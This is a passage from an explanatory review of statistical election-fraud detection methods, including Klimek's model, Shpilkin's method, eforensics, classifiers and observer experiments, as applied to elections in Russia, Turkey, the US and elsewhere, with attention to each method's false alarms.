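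The 2003 estimate is harder to accept. Kobak and colleagues found no excess of whole-number percentages in that election, and observers considered it relatively clean. Officials may have stuffed ballots without aiming for round figures, or the model may have mistaken honest differences between Russian regions for fraud. The model's margins of error can't show which explanation is right. The margin on f_i for 2011 is only about one percentage point, but it measures how much the estimate varies when the computer repeats the search, and every repetition makes the same assumptions about honest voting. Mebane later built a model that handles uncertainty differently.

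### Honest voters can produce a tail

An honest election can produce more than one cluster in a country with large regional differences. In the Canadian election that Klimek's team studied, the winning Conservatives got 16.5% of the vote in Quebec and more than 40% in eight of the other twelve provinces and territories. The fingerprint has two clusters, with similar turnout but different vote shares. Vote share doesn't rise with turnout from one to the other, and the model correctly found no fraud.

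Local mobilisation is harder to rule out because it can raise turnout and support together. In Finland, a populist party, the True Finns, campaigned successfully across most of the country but not around Helsinki, where the election's winner, the National Coalition Party, did unusually well. The main cluster spread in two directions. Klimek and colleagues acknowledged that such differences can affect f_i, but argued that they can't explain large numbers of units with 100% turnout and 100% support. That seems right for a cluster as large as Russia's in 2011, but innocent explanations are much more plausible for the tail between the main cluster and the extreme one.

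The same problem arises if rural people vote at higher rates than city dwellers and also prefer the governing party. A national plot of the party's vote share against turnout will then slope upwards even if every official counts honestly. Analysts can reduce the problem by comparing each precinct only with its neighbours, as Klimek's team later did for Turkey.

### Turkey from 2017 to 2023

In April 2017, Turkish voters chose by 51.4% to 48.6% to approve a constitution that gave President Erdoğan far more power. Videos appeared to show officials stuffing ballots, and observers reported police at polling stations and last-minute changes to the rules on which ballots were valid. Klimek, Jiménez and colleagues fitted the model to 153,701 polling stations in *Forensic analysis of Turkish elections in 2017–2018* (2018). With so many stations, they could compare the simulated and real fingerprints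 directly, rather than just vote shares.

They estimated that 11.4% of stations in the 2017 vote had results distorted as ballot stuffing would distort them, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. In the 2018 elections, the figure was 14.8% (±4.5) for the presidency and 8.7% (±4.6) for parliament. They saw no sign of extreme fraud. The paper describes the 2017 result as a trace of ballot stuffing, but the estimated α was 0.3, which in the model means that votes were more often taken from the other side than added. Average turnout was 86%, so officials had few absent voters in whose names they could add ballots.

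To allow for geography, the team converted each station's figures into standard scores. For turnout, this is the station's turnout minus its district's average, divided by the district's standard deviation. They then compared small stations with large ones, on the theory that voters are easier to intimidate where everybody knows each other and observers seldom visit. They used 21 trustworthy elections in ten countries to measure how much small and large stations normally differ. Small Turkish stations had higher turnout and more "Yes" votes than normal differences would explain, though the gap was smaller than in Russia or Venezuela.

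Coercion could explain the gap, but so could ordinary differences between villages and towns within a district, which the standard scores do not remove. The reference elections are a good check only if villages and towns in those countries differ politically about as much as they do in Turkey. The team's suspicions had some outside support, since the strongest signal in 2017 came from Şanlıurfa province, which also stood out in 2018, when two observers there filmed an attempt to stuff ballots.

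The referendum was close, and the team concluded that distortions of this size might have been just large enough to turn a "No" majority into a "Yes". The abstract mistakenly describes removing the anomalies as changing the result from "No" to "Yes". *Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election reveals extreme vote swings*, the follow-up study by Klimek, Aykaç and Thurner (2023), gives the correct direction, from "Yes" to "No".

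That study estimated that 2.4% of ballot boxes were affected in the first round of the 2023 election and 1.9% in the second, neither of which differs significantly from zero. It also re-estimated the 2018 presidential election after leaving out boxes where turnout or Erdoğan's share was 25% or lower, and got 8.5% (±3.9), compared with 14.8% in the earlier paper. The two estimates are statistically compatible, but they vary too much with the choice of analysis to be treated as measurements of how many stations cheated. Klimek and colleagues also found unusually large swings to Erdoğan between the two rounds in places with only one or two ballot boxes. They put the effect at 342,000 votes, far too few to account for the 4.4-point winning margin.

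### Shpilkin's method

Klimek's model estimates the number of affected precincts. Analysts of Russian elections generally estimate the number of false votes with a simpler method from Sergey Shpilkin, a physicist who co-wrote the study on whole-number percentages. Shpilkin developed it from the work of John Brady Kiesling, an American diplomat who studied how the split between candidates changes with turnout, according to the Russian news outlet Meduza's *Russian state officials say ruling party United Russia won 58%* (2026).

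The analyst first adds up the votes for the ruling party and for all its rivals at each level of turnout. If voting is honest and support is unrelated to turnout, the two curves have the same shape and differ only in height. The analyst then finds a range of low turnout in which the ruling party's share stays roughly constant, and takes its share there, p, as its true support. If the party officially has W votes and its rivals have R, then

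anomalous votes = W − R × p / (1 − p)

Suppose the party wins 35% of the vote in honest precincts and its rivals win 65%. If the rivals have 100,000 votes nationally, the party should have about 53,800 (100,000 × 35/65). If officials report 150,000 votes for the party, about 96,200 of them are anomalous. The party's official share is then 60%, and its corrected share is 35%.

The corrected share always equals p. The precincts in the tail affect the number of anomalous votes but not the estimate of the party's true support, which comes entirely from the precincts the analyst chose as honest. If the right baseline were 40%, the same official figures would contain about 83,300 anomalous votes.

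Regional differences can also produce a large count of anomalous votes without any fraud. In a hypothetical country with honest elections, a million registered voters live in cities and a million in villages. Turnout is 50% in the cities, where the ruling party wins 30% of the vote, and 75% in the villages, where it wins 60%. The party gets 600,000 votes in total and its rivals get 650,000. An analyst who uses the 30% share from the low-turnout cities as a baseline will expect the party to get about 279,000 votes against its rivals' 650,000, and will classify its other 321,000 votes as anomalous.

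Vote switching causes a different error. If the party's true support is 35% and officials switch 30,000 votes to it in high-turnout precincts, the method reports about 46,000 anomalous votes. This is because each switched vote also lowers the rivals' total, which the analyst uses to calculate the party's expected vote. Switching votes in low-turnout precincts can instead make the fraud look smaller, because turnout there stays low and the analyst may include these precincts in the baseline, which raises p.

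The method has nevertheless given fairly plausible results for Russian parliamentary elections. Shpilkin, in *Statistical estimates of vote counting fraud in Russian federal elections*, estimated that United Russia received 12.6 million fraudulent votes in 2016. For 2021, he estimated 13.8 million anomalous votes and true support of 31–33%, against an official 49.82%. Free Russia Foundation (2026) compares this estimate of support with a pre-election approval rating of about 30% from the Levada Center, an independent pollster. The poll doesn't depend on official counts, though a party's approval rating can differ from its vote share and Russians may not answer pollsters freely.

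Russian election monitors at Golos analysed the 2021 results too. They used a statistical procedure to find the half of the polling stations that clustered most tightly, and took the centre of that cluster, where turnout was 38%, as the honest result. They warned that both this procedure and their other estimate break down in heavily falsified regions. If most stations in a region report falsified results, the tightest cluster may consist of those stations.

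By the 2024 presidential election, this had become a national problem. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 22 million fake votes cast for Putin in presidential election* (2024) used Shpilkin's method to estimate how many of Vladimir Putin's official 64.7 million votes were fake. But when Meduza's journalists plotted the results, they found only the tail, with no cluster of ordinary precincts. Without an honest cluster there is no good way to choose p, so the 22 million figure is a rougher guess than the earlier estimates. Some precincts also seem to have reported the results they were told to report. In the city of Stary Oskol, for example, all 136 polling stations reported 47% turnout on the first day, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Fake it till you make it* (2024).

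### The State Duma election of September 2026

Russia elected a new State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 18–20 September 2026. United Russia officially won 58% of the party-list vote on a turnout of almost 60%, and took a record 349 of the 450 seats, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Duma Elections and the Politics of War* (2026).

The most detailed estimate of fraud comes from the investigative outlet IStories. *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated* (Khairutdinov, 2026) used results from the evening of 21 September, when the election commission had entered 94% of the count. Its baseline was precincts with 20–29% turnout, where United Russia's share did not yet rise with turnout. This baseline implied that the party's true support was no more than 35% and that about 18.4 million of its 30 million paper votes were anomalous.

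These figures are consistent. Subtracting 18.4 million from 30 million leaves 11.6 million. If that is 35% of the honest vote, the other parties had about 21.5 million votes. The reported total is then 51.5 million, and 30 million is 58% of it.

The exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe arrived at 34% with the same method, according to Meduza's *Novaya Gazeta Europe* (2026). Meduza's *Proof that Russia's 2026 State Duma elections were the dirtiest parliamentary elections* (2026) plots preliminary results from 82,124 precincts, about 85% of the total. The plot shows a small cluster of ordinary precincts at about 35% and a much denser tail than in 2021.

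The close agreement is limited evidence that the estimates are right, because all three analyses use incomplete official results from the days after the vote and make the same assumptions. They assume that enough precincts counted honestly, that these are the precincts in the low-turnout cluster, and that people elsewhere in the country would have voted in about the same proportions. If one of these assumptions is wrong, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. IStories' baseline is far from the official turnout of almost 60%, and by its own account most polling stations were in the tail. Leonid Volkov of Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation criticised the method for this reason. He argued that it worked when a clear core of honest stations stood apart from a relatively small number of dishonest ones, and that this was no longer the case by 2026.

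Shukshin (2026), in *Here's How We Know Russia's Elections Were Fixed*, gave a much wider range of 9 to 18 million false votes, depending on the data and the method. Nine million would still be massive fraud, but if that many of the paper votes in the IStories data were false, and all of those were stuffed, United Russia's real share would have been about 49% instead of 35%.

Shukshin, an election analyst who calls Shpilkin his teacher, chose not to use Shpilkin's method because it was designed to detect stuffing. In Moscow he found 73 cases in which officials had changed already published results, all by moving votes from one party to another and none by stuffing. United Russia was not the only beneficiary. A Just Russia, a small party at risk of missing the threshold for seats, gained about 60,000 votes around midday on 21 September, according to another analyst, Stanislav Andreychuk, in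 Meduza's *‘One phone call, and they rewrote the number’* (2026). Shpilkin's method looks for votes added to the leading party, so it would count these as votes for that party's rivals.

In Meduza's plots, United Russia's share in the honest cluster rose from about 30% in 2021 to about 35% in 2026. The party may have become more popular, which Meduza considers a reasonable interpretation, with qualifications, but vote switching in low-turnout precincts would have produced the same rise.

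It seems very likely that several million of United Russia's votes were false. The tail is far too large to attribute comfortably to regional differences like Quebec's, and rural voters don't easily explain the unnatural clustering at round percentages in earlier Russian elections. The 34–35% figure is less certain. Even if it is correct, it measures support only among the parties allowed to run, and the Supreme Court had barred Yabloko, the only anti-war party, six weeks before the vote.

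### Electronic votes without precinct results

IStories left Moscow out of its analysis. About 80% of the city's votes were electronic, and the authorities published them without a breakdown by polling station. The analysis also excluded electronic votes from 32 regions. Its estimate of 18.4 million anomalous votes therefore covers only paper votes from outside Moscow and does not include any fraud in the electronic count.

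Analysts need results from many precincts to find a fingerprint, because the evidence lies in how those results vary. If somebody adds 100,000 votes for the ruling party to a city's electronic total, turnout and the party's share both rise, but the analyst sees only one point on the plot. In Golos's charts for 2021, Moscow's electronic vote appears as a spike at 95% turnout. Analysts can compare the electronic result with the city's paper ballots, but online voters may differ politically from paper voters, and the comparison gets weaker as fewer people use paper. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that only 142,000 of more than 3 million votes in Moscow's 2024 city elections were on paper, and it expected electronic voting to spread to other regions with a tradition of protest.

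Shortly before the 2026 election, IStories reported that the new national election system made it possible to tamper with results and upload unverified electronic totals. A weakness of this kind shows that fraud was possible, but none of this proves that officials falsified the electronic vote. Without precinct results, an outside analyst has little chance of finding out whether they did.

Electronic voting leaves one new trace, the time at which people vote. In Riddle's *Why Russia's electronic voting system threatens electoral integrity worldwide*, Shukshin calculates that in most regions holding elections in 2025, half of the electronic voters had voted within the first three or four hours of a three-day election. Those hours fell at the start of the working day on Friday, which suggests that many people voted at work under their managers' supervision. This is evidence of pressure on real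 voters, but it can't show whether the system recorded their votes correctly. Analysts can use it only while the authorities keep publishing the times.

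## Models that estimate the amount of fraud

Klimek's model estimates the share of precincts with inflated results, and Shpilkin's method estimates the number of anomalous votes nationwide. Neither identifies which precincts were affected, which is what a court or recount team most needs to know. Mebane's eforensics model is meant to identify them using a formula for how fraud changes a precinct's results, while machine-learning classifiers are trained to do so on examples already labelled as fraudulent or clean.

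### How eforensics works

Eforensics requires the number of eligible voters, votes cast and votes for the leading candidate in each precinct. It treats every precinct as having no fraud, incremental fraud or extreme fraud, a classification the analyst can't observe directly. As in Klimek's model, incremental fraud shifts a moderate share of other votes and abstentions to the leader, and extreme fraud shifts nearly all of them.

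*Developments in Positive Empirical Models of Election Frauds* (Ferrari, McAlister and Mebane, 2018) keeps Klimek's formula for the leader's votes, but the general version of its model replaces x and x^α with two separate proportions. The first, m, is the proportion of non-voters whom officials record as voting for the leader, and the second, s, is the proportion of opposition votes that they reassign to the leader. In *Election Forensics*, slides for a talk to journalists, Mebane (2024) calls the first kind of vote "manufactured" and the second "stolen".

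Suppose 1,000 people are eligible, true turnout is 60% and the leader's true share is 50%. If m is 0.2 and s is 0.1, officials manufacture 80 votes and steal 30. They report 680 votes cast and 410 for the leader, so reported turnout is 68% and the leader's reported share is 60%.

The analyst sees only the reported figures and has to infer from them whether fraud occurred. An honest precinct could also report 68% turnout and 60% support, so the model compares each precinct with others in the area. If most of them are close to 60% turnout and 50% support, a precinct reporting 68% and 60% is more likely to be fraudulent. The analyst can give each province or county its own baseline, so that a region where the leader is popular doesn't look suspicious as a whole.

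The estimation is Bayesian, which means it starts with a range of plausible values for every unknown quantity and updates them using the election results. The calculation is too complicated to do directly, so a computer uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw thousands of possible solutions, favouring those that fit the data well. Each solution assigns every precinct to a type. If a precinct is classed as fraudulent in 80% of the solutions, its estimated probability of fraud is 80%. The analyst can also add up the fraudulent votes in each solution and report the average, with a range that contains, say, 99.5% of the totals.

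Hicken and Mebane recommend mapping these estimates to find where fraud is concentrated, and testing whether high values cluster more than they would by chance. A cluster might show that officials worked together, though people who know the area may have a more innocent explanation.

Mebane, for example, applied the model to Uganda's 2011 presidential election. It classified 3,921 of 23,827 polling stations as incremental fraud and 447 as extreme fraud. It estimated that about 313,000 votes were fraudulent (range 281,000 to 343,000), with about 225,000 of them manufactured and the rest stolen. The estimated total equals 5.7% of the winner's votes, far too few to have changed the result.

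For Ohio in the 2004 US presidential election, the model estimated about 178,000 fraudulent votes, or 6.4% of the winner's total. Taken literally, this means that a larger share of the winner's votes was fraudulent in Ohio than in Uganda. The model was probably also counting things that aren't fraud, possibly including mobilisation by churches. Mebane compared the flagged precincts with the locations of 41 megachurches. Outside areas near precincts with an African American majority, the model flagged 22% of precincts within 16 miles of a megachurch and 18% of those further away. The gap is small, but it is in the direction church mobilisation would produce.

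### Voters who look like fraud

In the example above, a campaign could have brought 80 extra supporters to the polls and won over 30 opponents. The precinct would then have reported the same 680 votes, with 410 for the leader, all of them genuine. In the model, mobilisation looks like manufactured votes, and strategic votes for the leader by supporters of weaker candidates look like stolen votes.

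Mebane also warns about lost votes, which people would have cast but didn't. If opposition supporters stay home in some precincts, the leader's share rises there while turnout falls. The model has no category for this, because every type of fraud it includes adds votes to the leader.

Ferrari and colleagues trace the problem to the theory behind the model. People imitate each other, so precincts bunch together at particular levels of turnout and support. The model treats extra bunches as signs of fraud, but Mebane has argued that strategic behaviour creates them too.

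They also tested an early version of eforensics on simulated elections with 750 precincts each. In some, local characteristics affected both turnout and support for the leader. The model's estimates were close to the truth when it included those characteristics. Without them, it put 35–37% of precincts in the incremental-fraud category, even though the simulation contained no fraud. Analysts of real elections are usually closer to the second situation. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge that data on every relevant feature of a precinct will rarely be available, and baselines for each county capture only the differences between counties.

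The model estimated that there was practically no fraud in Brazil's 2014 presidential election, whether or not it included data on income, inequality and race. But the researchers had combined the results into totals for whole towns, which may have hidden fraud at individual polling stations.

Germany is a useful test case because strategic voting is common there. Voters cast one vote for a local candidate and another for a party list, and supporters of small parties often give the first to a bigger party's candidate. In *Frauds, strategies and complaints in Germany*, Mebane, Klaver and Miller (2016) classified the complaints that people made about federal elections between 1949 and 2009. For the 2005 and 2009 elections, they found that estimates from a fraud model of this type were related both to the complaints and to measures of strategic voting.

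The link with complaints is mildly encouraging, although a complaint is not proof of fraud. The link with strategic voting is more serious, because a high estimate could come from fraud or strategic voting. Mebane accepts this. *His model was built to detect voter fraud* (Walker and Huseman, 2026) quotes him as saying that "nothing about the model per se" can separate malevolent distortions from strategic behaviour when both occur in the same election.

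### Pennsylvania in 2024

In 2025 Mebane applied eforensics to Donald Trump's victory in Pennsylvania, using data from the Election Truth Alliance, a non-profit that questions the 2024 results. *More on election fraud claims in Pennsylvania*, a blog post, reproduces the estimate of 225,440 fraudulent votes, with a range of 207,757 to 252,978. Trump's margin over Kamala Harris was 120,266 votes. The Alliance presented the analysis as expert confirmation of its own claims and cited it in a lawsuit. A judge dismissed the suit but allowed the group to refile, and the new version did not mention Mebane.

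Even the bottom of the range is well above the margin. But the range measures the estimate's precision assuming the model is right, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the model counted votes produced by enthusiasm as fraudulent. Mebane raises this possibility on the seventh page of his paper, writing that "maybe most or almost all" of the incremental manufactured votes are false positives caused by strategic behaviour. His most conservative estimate of fraudulent votes was also well below Trump's margin.

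Walker and Huseman consulted ten specialists, and all of them doubted that the model can accurately detect fraud in American elections. Three of them, Michael Alvarez, Justin Grimmer and Marc Meredith, ran it on simulated data with no fraud, and it still estimated about as much fraud as Mebane had found in Pennsylvania. Registered Republicans also turned out at higher rates than registered Democrats in nearly every county, which Meredith considers a better explanation than ballot stuffing.

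Mebane replied that the simulation result was "no surprise", because data without intentional fraud can still contain mobilisation and strategic behaviour. This is true, but by saying it he concedes the critics' point. He defines fraud as a malevolent distortion of voters' intentions, whether or not anyone acted improperly, and Alvarez objects that no one else uses the word that way. The figure for Pennsylvania is much easier to defend as an estimate of anomalous votes than as an estimate of fraud.

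Mebane prefers to test the model against court decisions. In Uganda's 2006 presidential election, the courts confirmed 355 cases of malpractice among 19,786 polling stations, and these were more common where the model estimated more fraudulent votes. But the relationship is weak. His regression implies that a station with no estimated fraudulent votes had about a 1.6% chance of a confirmed allegation, compared with about 2.4% for a station with 100.

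He also found that the estimates were related to annulments in France's 2017 parliamentary election and Mexico's 2006 presidential election. In both analyses he divided the estimated number of fraudulent votes by the winning margin. Courts have more reason to annul a close result, so closeness may partly explain the relationship. The court evidence suggests that the model detects some real misconduct, but not that it accurately estimates the number of fraudulent votes.

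Kirill Kalinin, who worked on forensic methods with Mebane, told Walker and Huseman that methods like eforensics work "well on autocracies" but that he was less sure about democracies. This seems sensible, since where fraud is common, false alarms make up a smaller share of the flags.

### Learning from labelled examples

A researcher can train a classifier without a formula for fraud by giving it data from precincts or elections with known labels. The classifier learns which combinations of features go with each label. The labels are hard to get because people who commit fraud rarely admit it.

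One solution is to train models on simulated election results that include fraud. *With a Little Help From the Crowd* (Koenig 2024) describes several studies that did this. Cantú and Saiegh (2011) trained a classifier on simulated results, some with stolen votes, and used it with Benford's law to look for vote stealing in the province of Buenos Aires between 1931 and 1941. Zhang, Alvarez and colleagues (2019) simulated ballot stuffing as well as vote stealing. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on turnout and vote shares, and applied it to Argentine elections of 2013 and 2015. The labels in simulated data are always correct, but both the fraudulent and the honest votes are only as realistic as the researchers made them.

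Montgomery and colleagues (2015) used real elections instead. They took their labels from a dataset that records how national elections around the world were conducted, and combined forensic indicators with information about each country's circumstances. According to Koenig, their model correctly identified 61% of fraudulent elections and 94% of clean ones. But a model can't learn where in a country the fraud took place from a single label for the whole country.

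Koenig based his own labels on reports of violations from Russian citizens. He obtained about 5,600 of the reports that the monitoring group Golos collected by phone, text message and internet during the 2011 and 2012 elections. For each of roughly 2,700 districts, he calculated 14 forensic indicators, including digit tests, Rozenas's measure of suspicious vote shares and estimates from eforensics. He then trained a model called Bayesian Additive Regression Trees to predict from these indicators whether anyone had reported fraud in the district. The model combines 100 decision trees and fits each one to the errors left by the others.

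More than 80% of districts had no fraud report in each of the two years, but some of them may still have had fraud. Moscow and St Petersburg accounted for 43% of the election-day irregularities reported in 2011, while many rural areas with a reputation for fraud had none. A model trained on all the districts might therefore learn to predict where people know about Golos. To reduce this problem, Koenig also trained it on three smaller samples. The first contained only cases with a report of some kind, such as illegal campaigning, so that a missing fraud report was less likely to mean that nobody was watching. The second contained districts that had a fraud report in one election but not the other, and the third combined both restrictions.

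He tested each version on cases he had held back from training. He also compared its estimates with experts' ratings of electoral corruption in 83 regions and with a national record of manipulation from 2000 to 2018.

| Training sample | Cases | Fraud cases identified | Other cases identified | Correlation with regional ratings | Correlation with national record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All districts | 5,462 | 63% | 76% | −0.22 | −0.42 |
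| Any report | 1,370 | 73% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Changed between elections | 872 | 56% | 52% | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Both restrictions | 218 | 73% | 59% | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The version trained on all districts predicted the held-back cases fairly well, but its fraud estimates were lower where the experts saw more fraud. It had apparently learned to predict reporting rather than fraud, and Koenig would not have noticed without the outside benchmarks. He chose the version with both restrictions because it matched those benchmarks best.

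That result is promising but rests on little data. The 73% and 59% are 16 and 13 correct answers out of 22 each, and the national record covers only nine elections. Koenig also used these correlations to pick the best of several versions, so they probably overstate a little how well the chosen version performs.

With this version, the average predicted level of fraud across regions rose from 32% in 2000 to about 50% in 2008, and was 48% in 2021. These figures are the share of votes that came from districts the model flagged, so they are an upper limit on the share that fraud affected. They don't show how many votes officials added or moved. The rise is more informative than the level because, if the labels are right, the model wrongly flags about four in ten clean districts, so its estimate of fraud would be substantial even in a completely honest election.

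The indicators the model used most were Rozenas's measure, whole-number turnout percentages, and how strongly the ruling party's vote rose with turnout beyond what its overall share would predict. This ranking is not decisive, because even the least used of the 14 indicators accounted for 6.0% of the decision rules, compared with 7.1% each if all had been equally useful. Unexpectedly, the districts with the strongest evidence of whole-number turnout were no more likely to have a fraud report.

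### Kinds of fraud the models have not seen

Koenig states that the estimates rest on two assumptions. The first is that reports and forensic indicators are connected only through fraud. The second is that every method of fraud officials used between 2000 and 2021 was also used in 2011 or 2012, and was noticed at least some of the time in those years. The second assumption becomes less plausible as methods change. For example, Moscow introduced large-scale electronic voting later, so the training data contain no falsified totals from such a system. The model could flag them only if they happened to disturb the indicators in the same way as fraud in the training data.

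Every classifier, whatever its labels, learns to recognise only the kinds of fraud in its training data. Researchers can include a new method in artificial data only if they have thought of it, and citizens can report it only if they have seen signs of it. More data of the same sort will make a classifier better at finding familiar frauds, but somebody has to discover a new kind by other means before a classifier can be trained to find it.

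Eforensics has a similar limit, although it doesn't learn from labelled examples. Its formula allows only one candidate or party to gain from fraud. If the analyst named United Russia as the leader, eforensics would therefore miss the votes that officials apparently moved to A Just Russia in 2026, as Shpilkin's method would.

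## Checking results against observers, tally sheets and ballots

False alarms can outnumber correct ones when a test is applied to whole elections, just as they can when it is applied to precincts. If officials falsified the count in 20 of 200 elections, a test that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 16 falsified elections and 18 others.

A second test with the same error rates, if it made its mistakes independently, would again flag about 13 of the 16 falsified elections but only about two of the 18 honest ones. But tests that use the same vote counts often make the same mistakes. If a ruling party has loyal supporters in villages with high turnout, both Shpilkin's method and eforensics can wrongly count their votes as fraud. Researchers therefore need evidence from outside the published results, such as observers' reports, copies of tally sheets and the ballots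 themselves. Without it they can't even work out a test's error rates, because they don't know which counts were false.

### Observers assigned at random

If researchers send observers to randomly chosen polling stations, those stations should differ from the others only by chance and by whatever fraud the observers prevent. Ruben Enikolopov and four colleagues used this idea in Moscow during Russia's December 2011 parliamentary election. According to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013), they randomly selected 156 of the city's 3,164 ordinary stations and kept the list secret until the last possible moment, even from the observers.

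United Russia officially won 46.6% of the vote in Moscow, but its share was 10.8 percentage points lower at polling stations with observers. This implies true support of about 36%, the figure given in the study's abstract on the blog Election Updates. The researchers estimate that at least 635,000 votes in the city were false.

They call this a lower bound because the observers didn't stop all the fraud. At 43 of the 156 stations, observers reported violations serious enough to compromise the count, and officials at many stations removed the observers before the end. Any fraud that continued in their presence made the gap between the two groups smaller. Officials may also have moved some of their ballot stuffing to stations without observers. Ichino and Schündeln, in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, designed an experiment on voter registration in Ghana around this problem,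 since party agents there could go to another registration centre. Such displacement matters a great deal to anyone studying whether observers reduce fraud, but it matters less for the Moscow estimate because the official total still includes the displaced false ballots.

The experiment also supports some of the forensic evidence. Nearly all of the excess whole-number percentages that Kobak and colleagues found came from 15 regions, including Moscow.

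Other Russian studies had much weaker results. *Election observer effects* (Buzin, Brondum and Robertson, 2016) reports that 768 observers, randomly assigned to polling stations in 21 cities in the same election, had small effects on turnout and on United Russia's vote. An evaluation of the monitoring group Golos by the American aid agency USAID (2022) found little evidence that its observers prevented ballot stuffing in either the parliamentary election or the presidential election that followed. A small effect could mean that there was little fraud to prevent or that officials cheated despite the observers. A small gap between observed and unobserved stations is therefore poor evidence of an honest election, even though a large gap is good evidence of fraud.

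### Photographs of tally sheets

After Afghanistan's parliamentary election of September 2010, officials posted a copy of each results form outside the polling centre and sent another copy away for totalling, which took about a month. In *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, Callen and Long (2015) had field staff photograph the posted forms the morning after the vote, and later compared them with the results on the election commission's website. The comparison covered 346 polling stations and about 48,000 candidate totals.

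The two records should have been identical, but they differed at 78% of the stations. This is weaker evidence of fraud than it seems, because each form listed about 139 candidates on average. If clerks had miscopied only 1% of the totals at random, about 75% of the forms would have contained at least one error.

The details provide better evidence. About 11% of the individual totals had changed, far more than careless copying would normally explain. In the most common pattern, found at 37% of stations, somebody had taken votes from some candidates and added more to others, raising the station's total by an average of 83 votes. Candidates connected to the officials in charge of adding up the votes gained about 3.5 votes per station, or 14% of their average. Callen and Long treat this result as speculative, partly because it disappears if they include three extreme values.

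The researchers also ran an experiment in which their staff delivered letters on election day to the managers of 238 of the 471 polling centres in the study. The letters explained that researchers would photograph the forms and look for later changes. Candidates' agents stole or damaged election materials at 8.1% of the centres that received a letter and 18.9% of the others. The letters reduced votes for politically powerful candidates from about 21 to about 15 per station. Clerks might make fewer honest mistakes if they expect a check, but it is hard to see why that would reduce powerful candidates' votes by a quarter. The letters did not seem to push fraud elsewhere, since having a neighbouring centre with a letter within a kilometre was associated with a further drop of about seven votes.

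The centres were all in provincial capitals and had the highest security rating, so the results may not apply to the rest of Afghanistan. Some forms were also missing from the walls. If people tore them down where they planned to change the totals, the study understates the fraud.

### Reading altered and untidy forms

For older elections, researchers may have only the tally sheets officials filed. In Mexico's 1988 presidential election, the authorities stopped publishing results on election night and announced days later that the ruling party's Carlos Salinas had won with 50.4%. The government destroyed the ballots in 1992, but the national archive kept the tally sheets, and political scientist Francisco Cantú photographed more than 53,000 of them.

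Cantú labelled 1,050 of the images by hand. Half showed suspicious alterations, such as crossed-out totals or extra digits squeezed in. The other half did not, although he deliberately included some sheets with innocent corrections. He used 900 images to train a neural network to recognise alterations and the rest to test it. The network correctly classified 85% of the altered sheets and 93% of the clean ones. It then flagged about 30% of the whole archive (some 16,000 sheets). Salinas's median share was 65% on the flagged sheets, and his average on the others was 47%. When Cantú ran the network on sheets from Mexico's 2015 election, where nobody seriously suspected tampering with the tallies, it flagged 5%.

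At these error rates, about one flag in six would be wrong. That is a much smaller share than in the example of the 200 elections, mostly because altered sheets were common in 1988. The true error rate is probably somewhat higher, since Cantú chose particularly clear examples of alteration for training and testing. The network also can't detect a sheet that somebody replaced entirely.

Warner, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight?*, built on Cantú's method to examine forms from about 30,000 polling stations in Kenya's 2013 presidential election. They looked for edited totals, missing signatures or official stamps, and similar problems. Government and opposition strongholds had different kinds of problems, but on average the problems were unrelated to turnout, vote shares or winning margins. Forms were also no better at stations with randomly assigned observers.

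In Mexico's more recent elections of 2009, 2012 and 2015, about 40% of tally sheets also contained inconsistent totals, according to Warner and colleagues. *The Quality of Vote Tallies* (Challú, Seira and Simpser, 2020) traced such errors to officials' skills, their workload and the difficulty of the arithmetic, and found no sign that they reflected partisan manipulation. The errors could still change who won a very close race.

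A losing party can nearly always find some bad forms to show a court. The 1988 sheets are more convincing evidence than the Kenyan ones because the alterations coincided with a large advantage for one candidate.

### Runs of identical votes

When officials read ballots aloud one by one, the order of the votes can reveal fraud that doesn't show in the totals. Ballots from a well-mixed box come out in more or less random order, while a bundle of false ballots may come out together.

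If half the voters support a candidate, the chance that 20 particular ballots in a row all include a vote for that candidate is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. In a count of 346 ballots, a run of 20 could start in 327 places, so the chance of seeing one anywhere is at most about 0.03%.

*Dual approach to proving electoral fraud via statistics and forensics* (Podlazov and Makarov, 2025) applied this reasoning to the September 2024 council election in Vlasikha, a closed military town near Moscow. Voting lasted three days. On the first two evenings, officials sealed the day's ballots in numbered security bags and locked them in a safe at the polling station. On the third evening, observers recorded the officials as they counted all the ballots.

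At station 220, three packs of identical ballots interrupted an otherwise mixed sequence. In total, 129 ballots were for the same five pro-government candidates, the same number of ballots as in the bag from the first day. Podlazov and Makarov calculated two probabilities for each station, one for the longest run and one for how rarely the sequence switched between ballots with and without a vote for a candidate. At five of the nine stations, the probability of an honest count producing such a sequence was less than one in a billion.

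This study is unusually valuable because it includes physical evidence. Photographs and videos show that the sealing tape on bags at seven stations had changed overnight. At one station, somebody had replaced the entire bag with a factory-made duplicate with the same serial number and forged signatures. After some refinement, the statistical and physical evidence agreed at eight of the nine stations, seven of them fraudulent and one honest. At the ninth, station 220, the images were too poor to tell.

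The refinement was necessary because the original tests missed the fraud at station 217, where the staff had mixed the ballots thoroughly. Podlazov and Makarov found it by testing for ballots that marked all five leading candidates, but they adjusted the test after it had failed, so it needs a trial elsewhere. At the honest station, one test gave a probability of 0.6%, which most researchers would call significant, so the method needs a very strict threshold to avoid false alarms. Makarov is a member of the town's election commission and reported the fraud to the police, so he isn't disinterested, although other people can check the recordings.

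Mixing the ballots can't hide how similar they are. Voters could choose up to five of 11 candidates, so there were 1,023 ways to fill in a valid ballot. The companion paper, *Statistical study of the transcript of vote counts in multi-member constituencies* (2025), reports that only one of the 473 ballots at the honest station was marked for exactly that station's top five candidates, compared with 262 of 388 at station 214.

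### Parallel vote tabulation

In a parallel vote tabulation, observers record the results at a random sample of polling stations and use them to estimate the national result. If the official result is well outside the margin of error, somebody has probably changed the totals after they left the polling stations. Observer groups have used the method since the 1980s, according to Callen and Long. Callen and Long's photographs also allow results to be compared at each individual station.

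The sample size depends mainly on how much stations differ from each other. If s is the standard deviation of a candidate's share across stations of similar size, and n is the number of stations in the sample, then

margin of error (95%) ≈ 1.96 × s / √n

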